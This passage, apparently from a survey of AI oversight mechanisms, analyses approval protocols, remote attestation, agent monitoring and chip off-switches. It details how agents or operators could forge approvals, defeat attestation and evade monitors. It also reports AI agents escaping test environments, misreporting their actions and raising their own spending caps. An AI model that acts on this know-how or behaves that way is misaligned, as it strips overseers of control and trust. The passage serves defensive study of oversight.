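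People can't memorise many such values, so they would read them from a printed sheet, which Basin and colleagues count as a trusted device. Their example is the voting scheme SureVote, which gives each voter a sheet with a different random code for every candidate. The same idea could work for a short list of orders to an AI system, with one code for "stop agent 7" and another for "resume agent 7". It wouldn't work well for payments, because nobody can print a code for every possible amount and recipient.

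### The two conditions in Theorem 7

Adding a trusted entity isn't enough by itself, because the agent might imitate that too. Theorem 7 says exactly which channels the trusted entity needs. Write *ℓ(X→Y)* for the label on the channel from X to Y. A complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these hold:

- The device can show the person something the agent can't read, or the person can tell the device something the agent can't forge: *ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec}* or *ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}*.
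- The service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can tell the service something the agent can't forge: *ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec}* or *ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}*.

Breckenridge and colleagues reuse the argument from Theorem 4 to show that the channels are necessary. If the link between the device and the person lacks the required protection, the agent can run a copy of the person and answer the device's requests itself. If the link between the device and the service lacks it, the agent can also run a copy of the device, and the service enrols the copy's key.

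To show that the channels are sufficient, they give protocols that work. Suppose the device has its own keypad, which the agent can't operate, and one trustworthy channel to the service. Enrolment takes three steps:

1. The device generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It sends the public key *vk* to the service over the authentic channel.
3. The service stores *vk*.

Later, the agent wants to pay a supplier 400 dollars:

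4. The service sends the request *m*, "pay 400 dollars to this supplier", to the platform, and the platform displays it to the person.
5. If the person agrees, they enter *m* on the device's keypad.
6. The device signs what the person entered and returns the signature *π* through the platform.
7. The service checks *π* against *m* and *vk*, and pays if the check succeeds.

The platform handles both the request and the signature, but this doesn't help the agent. If the platform displayed a request for $4 instead of $400, the person would enter $4, and the device's signature wouldn't match the request the service holds.

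To save the person from typing out every payment, a device with a trustworthy screen can display *m* itself and let the person press a button to approve it. If the device has no trustworthy input but the agent can't read its screen, it can show the request with a fresh random code. The person types both into the ordinary computer, and the device signs only if the code that comes back matches that request. The agent sees the code only after the person types it, and can use it only for the action the person has just approved.

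The security proof for these protocols shows that the service ends up with the real device's key or none at all, and that the device signs only what the person approved. Both results assume that nobody can forge a signature or guess a fresh random value. Breckenridge and colleagues treat this as an absolute rule in their model and leave a version with limited computing power and small chances of error to future work.

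### Attested keys and delegating humans

In step 2 of the protocol, the service receives a public key over a channel where the agent can't insert anything. In practice, the service usually gets the key over the internet, possibly through the agent's platform, so the agent could have substituted its own key.

A service can use *attestation* to confirm that a genuine device generated a key. The device provides signed evidence of this, which the service checks against the manufacturer's root of trust. Attestation covers only keys that the device generated itself. If the service creates a secret and sends it to the user, as many authenticator apps require, no device can certify that nobody else saw it in transit.

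Attestation is enough if the person wants to keep control. Breckenridge and colleagues also consider a *delegating human*, someone who wants the agent to approve its own actions. An employee who must approve 200 payments a day might copy the key to the agent's computer. The signatures would still verify. If a payment later turned out to be fraudulent, the employee could blame the agent, and nobody could tell from the signatures who had approved it.

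To prevent this, the device must make the key impossible to extract, even for its owner, and the attestation must confirm that it does. Breckenridge and colleagues call such a key *encumbered*. They distinguish *weak* inalienable approval, which holds if the human doesn't try to delegate, from *strong* inalienable approval, which holds even if the human does.

The strong version gives an employer or regulator evidence they can check. Breckenridge and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't say how a company should show it. A signature from an encumbered key would be evidence of oversight, though the employee could still press the button 200 times without reading the requests.

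The employee could still delegate approval by giving the device to a colleague. Only a fingerprint or similar check on every approval would prevent this. They could also build a machine that presses the button whenever the agent asks. The model's assumption that agents can't physically touch devices rules this out, much as the proof for Governable AI excluded physical attacks. Breckenridge and colleagues argue that the owner of such a machine could hardly claim that the agent had acted without their knowledge.

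### Which devices pass

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these conditions to existing products. They counted only properties that the service can verify, so even a good screen doesn't count if the service can't confirm that the device has one.

| Approval method | What decides the result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token that banks issue, with its own screen and keypad | meets both conditions with an encumbered key | strong |
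| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax hardware wallet, with a purpose-built app | meets both conditions with an encumbered key | strong |
| Ledger Nano X with a key from its recovery seed | the owner can copy the key | weak |
| FIDO2 security key, such as a YubiKey | no screen, so the platform describes the action | none |
| Countersign, a prototype phone app | meets both conditions if the phone's operating system is sound | strong |
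| World app, which certifies that a user is a unique human | software can imitate the tap that confirms | none |
| Duo Mobile and similar apps that ask for approval on a phone | the service can't verify where the key came from | none |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | the code isn't tied to any action | none |
| Code by text message or email | the agent may be able to read the code | none |

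The two Nano X entries describe the same hardware. Most Ledger apps use keys that the wallet computes from a recovery seed, a secret the owner writes down to restore their money if the device breaks. Anyone with the seed can recreate the key on another computer, so an owner who wants to delegate approval can give the seed to the agent. The stronger result requires a key that isn't computed from a seed and an app that displays the request before signing. The hardware allows this, but the apps Ledger currently ships don't provide it.

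A security key fails for a different reason. Its attested private key can't leave the hardware, and software can't press its button, but the device has no screen, so the platform can misdescribe what the person is approving. Rescorla and Korver described the same weakness in smartcards.

Some of the failures look easy to repair. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, the World app would provide the strong guarantee for actions registered in advance if the service required two checks, one of which exists only as a draft specification. Duo might already provide it on Android for a service that trusts Duo. The service would then have Duo's assurance that someone approved the action, but no signature to show anyone else.

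### Countersign

Countersign is Breckenridge and colleagues' attempt to get the strong guarantee from an ordinary phone. The phone serves as the trusted entity, so the agent must run elsewhere or at least not control the phone. When the agent requests an action, the app displays the text, the owner approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone signs the exact text on the screen. The core logic is short, at about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each of the Android and iPhone apps.

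At enrolment, Google or Apple vouches for the app and its key through remote attestation. On Android, the evidence covers the operating system as well as the app, and the phone's secure hardware certifies that every signature requires a fingerprint or face scan. Apple's evidence confirms that a genuine copy of the app is running on a genuine Apple device, but not whether the owner has jailbroken the device (removed Apple's restrictions on its software). On an iPhone, only the app reports that a signature requires a face or fingerprint scan, so this assurance depends on the operating system protecting the app from tampering.

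Even on Android, the secure hardware can confirm that a scan succeeded but not what was on the screen. The operating system has to ensure that the owner saw the text that the phone then signed. An attacker who controlled the operating system could show the owner one request and obtain a signature on another, the same weakness that ruled out security keys.

Google once offered a way around this with Android's *Protected Confirmation*, which used a hardware-protected screen. According to its documentation, the feature provides a high degree of confidence in the user's approval even if Android itself is compromised. Johnson explains in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a note accompanying the code change, that the feature was expensive for phone makers to maintain and that few app developers used it. He calls the remaining mechanisms "less secure" but more widespread. Breckenridge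 and colleagues want Google to bring back Protected Confirmation or offer an equivalent, and Apple to build one.

Attestation also describes the phone only at one moment. On Android, Countersign requests a new verdict from Google for each approval, but that verdict can miss a compromise that happened after the phone last started. On an iPhone, attestation can miss anything that happened after enrolment. The verdicts are also hard for outsiders to assess. BMI's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, part of the German government's documentation for a digital wallet, notes that it is unclear how Google's servers reach them. An outage at Google or Apple would prevent new owners from enrolling. The prototype has no procedure yet for an owner who loses the phone.

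Breckenridge and colleagues argue that Countersign is secure based on its design, but they report no trial against an attacker. They assume that an agent controls the owner's computer partly because language models can find unknown flaws in operating systems. That concern also applies to the phone Countersign uses, which has a large operating system and a permanent internet connection. A dedicated token with a small screen gives an attacker much less software to search, but billions of people already own a phone.

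The protocols protect actions that pass through a separate service. A company that wants to guard files on the agent's own machine would first have to build an isolated service there to hold them. Breckenridge and colleagues leave this problem open for the computers that run the most advanced models, where an agent might be able to administer the gate meant to supervise it.

### What a valid approval leaves open

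The decision bit *b_m* comes from outside the model, so the theorems hold even if the person approves every request without reading it. Many people seem to approve nearly every request with little review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see in Claude Code. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those commands are probably harmless.

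In a controlled study by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for using that filter by default, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so owners may do better than 13.6%. But the decline over a session fits what other companies have seen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic both describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause it.

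Replacing the person with a filter may catch more dangerous commands, but it removes the proof that a person approved the action, which inalienable approval is supposed to provide. Under Breckenridge and colleagues' definition, an action that only a filter has passed has no approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A person who reads a request carefully may still misunderstand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script can look routine whatever the script contains. Countersign would prove that the owner saw and approved that line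 of text, but this proof would give little assurance if the agent had written the script to mislead them.

Genuine approvals can also cause harm in combination. Suppose an owner approves "copy the database to the backup server" and then "delete the database". An agent that controls the platform can discard the first approval and deliver the second, though the owner never meant the deletion to happen without the copy. The service could avoid this by putting both steps into one request, but Breckenridge and colleagues leave such rules to the service's designers.

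The service also has to choose which actions need approval. If it asks about every action, people stop reading the requests, and if it asks too rarely, harmful actions go through without anyone being asked. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain cases. Anthropic's figures offer some support for asking less often but about larger decisions, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and only 3% of the single commands. However, plans also give people more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate may not come from closer attention.

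Another option is to let users write the rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

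The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18. But it blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points below the people who decided on each action individually and 14.5 points below the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and an inalienable approval protocol would have produced a valid proof for each of these approvals.

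## Remote attestation of the software and hardware an AI runs on

Suppose a regulator lets a company run a powerful model only behind a gate that cuts the model off when a signed stop order arrives. The company can publish all the gate's code for the regulator to read, but the server in the company's data centre might be running something else. The regulator therefore needs evidence about both the gate and the server that runs the model. Similarly, Google or Apple has to vouch for a phone before a bank trusts signatures from the phone app Countersign.

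*Remote attestation*, signed evidence from hardware about which software it loaded, is meant to settle this from a distance.

### How a server measures its own software

A server starts in stages, from code built into a chip through the firmware and the operating system to the programs. In *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register in the security hardware. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

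*new register = H(old register, hash of the next stage)*

Here *H* is a hash function, so the final value depends on every stage and on their order. An altered program can't hide its own hash, because the previous stage records it before the program runs.

The regulator's computer, called the verifier, then checks the server in five steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The hardware signs the nonce and the register with its attestation key and returns the result, called a report.
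3. The verifier follows the certificates from that key up to the manufacturer's root and checks the signature.
4. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. It compares the register with values approved in advance.

Step 3 relies on the key never leaving the hardware. *BOLT* (2025), which outlines this procedure for AI accelerators, describes keys that the manufacturer fuses into the device or that the device derives from its root of trust. It treats these keys as impossible to forge.

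After a successful check, the verifier can send the server something it needs, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights (the numbers learned in training). This suits a customer who owns the weights and rents the server, but it gives a regulator no leverage over a company that trained the model and already has the weights.

### An approved server and an altered one

Real registers hold hundreds of bits. In a toy version, every hash is a three-digit number and the register starts at 0. Each new register value is the last three digits of 7 × (old register value) + (hash of the next stage).

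| Stage | Approved server: hash | Register | Altered server: hash | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 417 | 417 | 417 | 417 |
| Operating system | 062 | 981 | 062 | 981 |
| Gate program | 885 | 752 | 204 | 071 |
| Model weights | 330 | 594 | 330 | 827 |

The regulator has examined the approved software and put 594 on its list. On the altered server, someone has removed the check for stop orders from the gate program. The weights are identical, but the register ends at 827 and step 5 fails.

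The toy formula is easy to cheat. If the altered server loaded one more file, with the hash 805, its register would return to 594. With a real hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a file.

The altered server can't report 594, because the hardware signs the value actually in its register. Resending a report from last week, when the server still ran the approved software, would fail because that report contains last week's nonce. But the server could forward the regulator's nonce to an approved server in the next rack and return that server's answer. This answer would pass all the checks above, because it accurately describes the approved server.

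The usual defence is to bind the report to the encrypted connection that carries it, but this is hard to get right. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing it. With all seven, a client could verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. The affected products include the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

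### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that hardware with a particular key loaded software with particular hashes when it last started, and that it signed the report after receiving the nonce. The nonce doesn't show when the hardware started, so a server that started in March can give a fresh report in June that describes what it loaded in March.

Approved software can have bugs that attestation doesn't detect. Faulty versions of go-tuf accepted outdated files because of a programming error, but they would have passed attestation as long as they were on the approved list.

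A hash also identifies a model without describing its behaviour. The nine models that raised their own spending cap in Breckenridge and colleagues' wallet test could have done so on fully attested servers. If someone has tested a model thoroughly, attestation can usefully show that the same weights are now in use, but it gives no more assurance about the model's behaviour than the tests did.

Even good tests of a model can miss a backdoor that depends on a malicious chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack in which researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida split a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. Without the malicious chip, the altered model misclassified images containing the attacker's trigger less than 1% of the time, and two standard scanners found nothing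 wrong. With the chip, the simplest version of the attack caused misclassification every time. The researchers used small classifiers and custom chips, which are very different from a data centre running a language model. But a verifier who compares software hashes would miss the change to the circuits, and has to trust everyone who designed and made the chip.

A report about one server also gives no information on whether a copy of the model is running elsewhere.

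Attestation therefore provides *loading-time integrity*, meaning that the server started with the approved software. *Running-time integrity*, meaning that nobody has changed the software or its data since then, needs separate protection. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes an attack that altered weights in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor (GPU) and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. A report on what the machine had loaded would have been the same before and after the attack. Researchers are working on attestation that covers a program's path through its instructions as it runs. *WarpGuard* (2026) is a step towards this for programs that run partly on a CPU and partly on a GPU.

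### What AI servers can attest in 2026

The main protection for running software is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. On servers, this is usually a *confidential virtual machine*. A cloud provider uses a program called a hypervisor to divide one physical server into several virtual machines, and it can normally read and change all of them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.

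NVIDIA extended this to AI chips with the H100, which it shipped in 2023, and Google announced confidential cluster machines with H100s in May 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the newer Blackwell generation works. The hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. The verifier receives a report from the processor on the virtual machine and a report from the GPU on itself. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain passes the check.

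The GPU's report doesn't identify the model. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of generative models, describes the H100 as measuring its own configuration, such as its firmware and whether its confidential mode is on. Evidence of which weights the server loaded has to come from software on the CPU side, which can hash them before passing them to the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, also makes the CPU the trust anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to the CPU's report. A genuine GPU report is of little help if someone can forge the CPU's report.

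### Altering a model's weights through the data centre

In October 2026 the hardware security firm Eclypsium showed how tampering with a model after it was loaded could affect a chatbot. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the firm's engineers remotely altered the weights of a model on an NVIDIA platform, and the model then gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would not have noticed it.

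The attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to either the server's *data processing unit* (DPU), a small computer that handles tasks such as network traffic, or its baseboard management controller, another small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Someone must also have disabled certain security settings.

NVIDIA replied that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts whom CNN consulted, agreed that the attack is fundamentally like others that use direct memory access, and saw no reason to doubt the results. A verifier still needs to know whether the operator of a particular server has turned these protections on. Attestation can help if the signed report covers those settings, because the verifier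 can then refuse any server that has them off.

Settings can change, though. NVIDIA's security team found that it could use one server's management controller to turn off Secure Boot, which stops a machine from starting with unapproved software.

### NVIDIA Sentry

A few weeks before CNN's report, NVIDIA announced a product for monitoring agents as they run. NVIDIA (2026) wrote in its launch post of 28 September that AI agents at several leading laboratories had broken out of their test environments, and that some had misreported what they did. To address this, the company offers OpenShell, which runs each agent in a restricted software environment, and Sentry, which monitors the agent from separate hardware.

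*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a server on which an agent's program runs on an ordinary processor and calls a model elsewhere. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, NVIDIA's current data processing unit (DPU), which sits on the only path between the program and the model. A component called DOCA Tower decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against a set of rules. Another, DOCA Argus, reads the memory in which the agent is running, so Sentry doesn't rely on the agent to report its own behaviour. The rules can take into account the hash of the agent's software package and whether its processes are intact.

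Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Cutting off access to the model is an attractive way to stop an agent, because the agent's program depends on the model to make decisions. This works only if the agent can't reach a model by another route. Sentry also works only on servers with BlueField-4 hardware.

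Sentry fills part of the gap that attestation leaves after loading, and it meets Dobrin and Chmiel's requirement that a control sit on the only path to the action. It also uses AI models to classify the agent's messages. Unlike the plain access rules, these classifiers are subject to the limits that Ball and colleagues proved for filters that judge text.

Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a DPU that can inspect the agent's memory and cut its connection. These abilities make the DPU useful for monitoring the agent, but also a good target for attackers. The 2026 talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, by Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov, demonstrated a way past secure boot on the previous model, the BlueField-3. Lyakhov used it to install malicious software that starts before the DPU's operating system, and from there he could attack the host server's memory. This doesn't show that the BlueField-4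 has the same flaw, but a verifier relying on Sentry should ask for attestation of the DPU as well as the server.

### Attacks on the hardware that signs the reports

Every check so far assumes that the attestation key is still inside the chip and that the chip signs only true measurements. Researchers broke both assumptions on current servers within a year.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe how they extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with the status "UpToDate", the best a verifier can require. They first disclosed the work in October 2025. With this key they could sign a report from any machine, describing any software. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They did this without breaking the GPU, by presenting a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own and supporting it with a forged processor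 report. In the toy example, the altered server could now report 594.

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged an attestation report without extracting a key. They started their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor, and Intel's trusted firmware signed a report giving it the measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's stronger memory protection mode would stop an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but it doesn't stop this forgery. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read its data. The effect on AMD's system is more limited.

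Both attacks need someone to fit a small device next to the server's memory. So does Battering RAM, an attack on an older generation of memory that De Meulemeester and others published a few weeks before TEE.fail. KU Leuven, De Meulemeester's university, put the cost of the Battering RAM device at under 50 euros. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

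Other attacks need no physical access. Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge AMD's attestation reports with a 100% success rate (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). StackWarp lets a host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine, so even an accurate report would not describe what the machine was doing (The Hacker News, *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026).

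| Attack | What it achieved | Access needed | Parts | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | broke memory protection on Intel and AMD servers | physical access and privileged software access | under €50 | outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | extracted Intel attestation keys and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine | physical access and control of the operating system | under $1,000 | outside the threat model |
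| StackWarp (2026) | ran code inside protected AMD virtual machines | administrator control of the host | none | processor updates |
| Fabricked (2026) | read protected memory and forged AMD reports | control of the host's firmware and hypervisor | none | firmware updates |
| DDRop (2026) | read protected memory and forged Intel reports | brief physical access and control of the host's software | $159 | outside the threat model |

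The $159 figure for DDRop doesn't include research or assembly. The researchers have published the designs, so anyone building another can skip most of the research.

AMD's updates for Fabricked did not end software-only attacks on its attestation. *Mior* (2026), which appeared in September from the same project, describes another attack that forges AMD's reports using only software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, also cites a paper on extracting the root seed of the attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, again using only software. That paper's title begins "Insecure Despite Proven Updated", which suggests that accepting only updated machines may not protect a verifier from this attack.

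### Why the manufacturers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the attack doesn't change its earlier position, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it will not provide a mitigation. AMD had given the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies also place DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

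The weakness arose when Intel dropped its defences against replay in order to protect up to 1 TB of memory on servers. Its earlier design for personal computers had those defences but protected only up to 512 MB. Without them, the processor can't tell whether the encrypted data it reads is the latest version, so an attacker can substitute older data, much as one could reuse the old signed rules in Governable AI. Large AI models need the larger memory, so they can't use the earlier design. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can fix the encryption in existing processors, and the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

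For most cloud customers, the exclusion is reasonable. A hospital that rents servers from a large provider mainly faces threats from intruders on the network and other customers on the same machine, and neither can walk into the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes this point about the tightly guarded data centres of cloud providers. The provider would also risk a lot by bugging a hospital's server, for little gain.

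Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to address. He has a point, because the industry sells confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker could reach a server through technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery or legal compulsion. Legal compulsion is a concern for customers with secrets that a government wants.

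### When the owner is the suspect

The regulator's position is much worse than the hospital's. It wants to know whether the company has removed the gate, but the company owns the building and employs the guards. Its engineers can choose the easiest server to attack and work on it uninterrupted for months. A verifier that keeps a list of known chips might notice if one key signed reports for a hundred servers, so the company might need to extract several keys. The equipment costs $1,000 and is reusable, so that is no great obstacle. DDRop suits this attacker especially well because the forged report is about the attacker's own virtual machine.

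The proposed remedies mostly rely on knowing where the chip is. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only individual processors known to be in safe places. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation report to understand how well the platform is physically protected, and offers certificates that let owners show which machines they control. This advice is sound for the hospital but circular for the regulator, because the certificate proves that the company under suspicion controls the machine.

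An owner may also be able to defeat protections other than memory encryption. In late 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate modified an NVIDIA mining card built around the same chip as the A100, an older AI accelerator. Kate permanently changed settings that NVIDIA had designed to be unchangeable. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that the card's usable memory rose from 8 GB to 80 GB, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board for the attack. Kate removed a product restriction and did not attack attestation. But the case shows that one owner with time and AI help can defeat a restriction built into a chip, and a company or a state would have far more of both.

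*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to govern AI systems in use. It finds that the underlying technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial production, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. The threats it names include operators who subvert attestation or lie about which model they are running.

If the owner is honest and the concern is the AI itself, the physical attacks matter less, because software can't fit a device to a memory slot. The AI could persuade or pay someone to do it, but that would give people a chance to notice. Fabricked and Mior are the greater worry. An AI agent that administers its own server could control the firmware and hypervisor, which is all the access Fabricked requires. The owner can reduce this risk by installing AMD's updates promptly and keeping the agent away from the host's firmware.

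If the owner is dishonest, the verifier needs its own physical controls, such as inspectors who can open the racks without notice or enclosures that erase a chip's keys when someone breaks in.

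## Chips that stop without a fresh signed licence

Even on trustworthy hardware, a signed stop order works only if it reaches the chip, and it may never reach a stolen or smuggled one. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location with no internet connection.

Petrie therefore reverses the default, so that the chip runs only while signed permissions keep arriving. Each permission is a *licence* that expires after a certain amount of use, so the authoriser can stop a chip by not issuing the next one. Many trains have a similar *dead man's switch*, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of it. Dobrin and Chmiel's safety kernel has the same fail-closed property for an agent's individual actions, while Petrie applies it to the chip itself, whatever software is running.

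### How an embedded off-switch works

The design puts thousands of small circuits called *security blocks* on each AI chip. Every block performs some minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data in one of two directions. Each block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's *usage allowance* is zero, and its part of the chip doesn't work.
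2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner forwards them to the authoriser.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
5. Each block checks that the licence matches its nonce and that the signature is valid under a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
6. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
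7. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops until a new licence arrives.

The block rejects altered and reused licences, so nobody has to trust the owner's computers or the network. It also stores no secret that an attacker could extract.

An old licence would work again only if a block happened to generate a nonce that the authoriser had already signed. To estimate the risk, Petrie imagines a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years. The paper gives the total as 36 trillion licences, but its factors multiply to about a tenth of that:

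10^3 × 10^6 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12

There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old one is about 1 in 10^26. The printed total, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, gives about 1 in 10^25, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. If all billion blocks generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any match would still be about 2 in a billion.

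This estimate assumes that the nonces are truly random. A biased generator could repeat a nonce much sooner, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. Some blocks could avoid randomness by using their own serial number and a counter that only goes up. About 2,000 bits of write-once memory would be enough for daily licences for five years.

### Why one chip needs thousands of blocks

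A compact circuit for the signature scheme needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100.

Petrie argues that an attacker with physical access has to defeat thousands of separate circuit blocks without damaging the logic next to them, which reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. If every block is necessary and the attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds against any single block 99.9% of the time has about a 1 in 22,000 chance (0.999^10,000) of getting past all 10,000.

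Both conditions are hard to meet. If the chip could still do useful work with half its blocks stopped, the same attacker would almost always succeed. Petrie therefore wants auditors to check that every path through the chip depends on several blocks. The blocks aren't independent if they all have the same design flaw, and independence doesn't help against a stolen signing key, because the thief can sign licences that every block accepts.

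For this reason, Petrie would mix several kinds of block on one chip. Some would use a different signature scheme, in case someone breaks the first. Others would share a secret key with the authoriser, which an attacker could steal from the chip. A third kind would use no cryptography and would instead store 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of those bits, chosen by the nonce. These blocks would have a limited life, because 100 licences could reveal half the secret.

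The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The licensing scheme would still serve its purpose if a laboratory unlocked one chip after months of work. A state that owns the chips and attacks them openly would be harder to resist, and Petrie treats resisting such a state as an ambition.

Nobody has tested the paper's design on a chip, and its sizes are taken from published circuits. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a flaw in them could stop lawful users from using the chip.

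The authoriser also has to sign a very large number of licences. In Petrie's example, a million chips need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 signatures a second. At that rate, the authoriser can't keep the signing key in a terminal that is switched off between uses, the way Wang and colleagues do for Governable AI. Unless one signature can cover many nonces, the key has to stay in constant use on machines with some outside connection, where it is easier to steal.

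### How long a licence should last

A chip with a one-day licence can run for at most one day after the authoriser refuses to renew it. If the chip last renewed just before a refusal at noon on Monday, it stops by noon on Tuesday. But if an accident cuts off the licence servers for three days from noon on Monday, every lawful chip also stops by noon on Tuesday, and its owner loses at least two days of work.

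With one-week licences that expire at different times through the week, the same three-day outage would stop about 43% of the lawful chips (three days out of seven). Owners could avoid this by renewing every day, so that their chips always had at least six days left, but a chip that was refused renewal would then also keep running for at least six days.

The chip can't distinguish a refusal from an outage, because in both cases no licence arrives. Any chip that can keep running through a three-day outage can therefore run for three days after a refusal. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. The backup helps more than a longer licence would, because it shortens the outage for lawful users without giving refused users more time.

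A "one-day" licence in this design permits as many operations as the chip can perform in a day at full speed. This limits a training run well, since the owner can't get more than a day's full-speed computation from it, but it is a weaker limit on an agent that does little computing. If the agent used 1% of the chip's capacity and nothing else ran there, the licence would last 100 days. Counting clock cycles, as Petrie's earlier firmware design does, comes closer to limiting time.

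The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre that has a power cut during a network outage can't resume work, even if its licences had days left.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or continue at reduced capacity when their licence expires. With reduced capacity, a hospital could keep a small model running if an outage prevented it from renewing its licence. An owner who had been refused a new licence could do the same, so this option suits a regulator worried about large training runs better than one trying to stop a particular agent.

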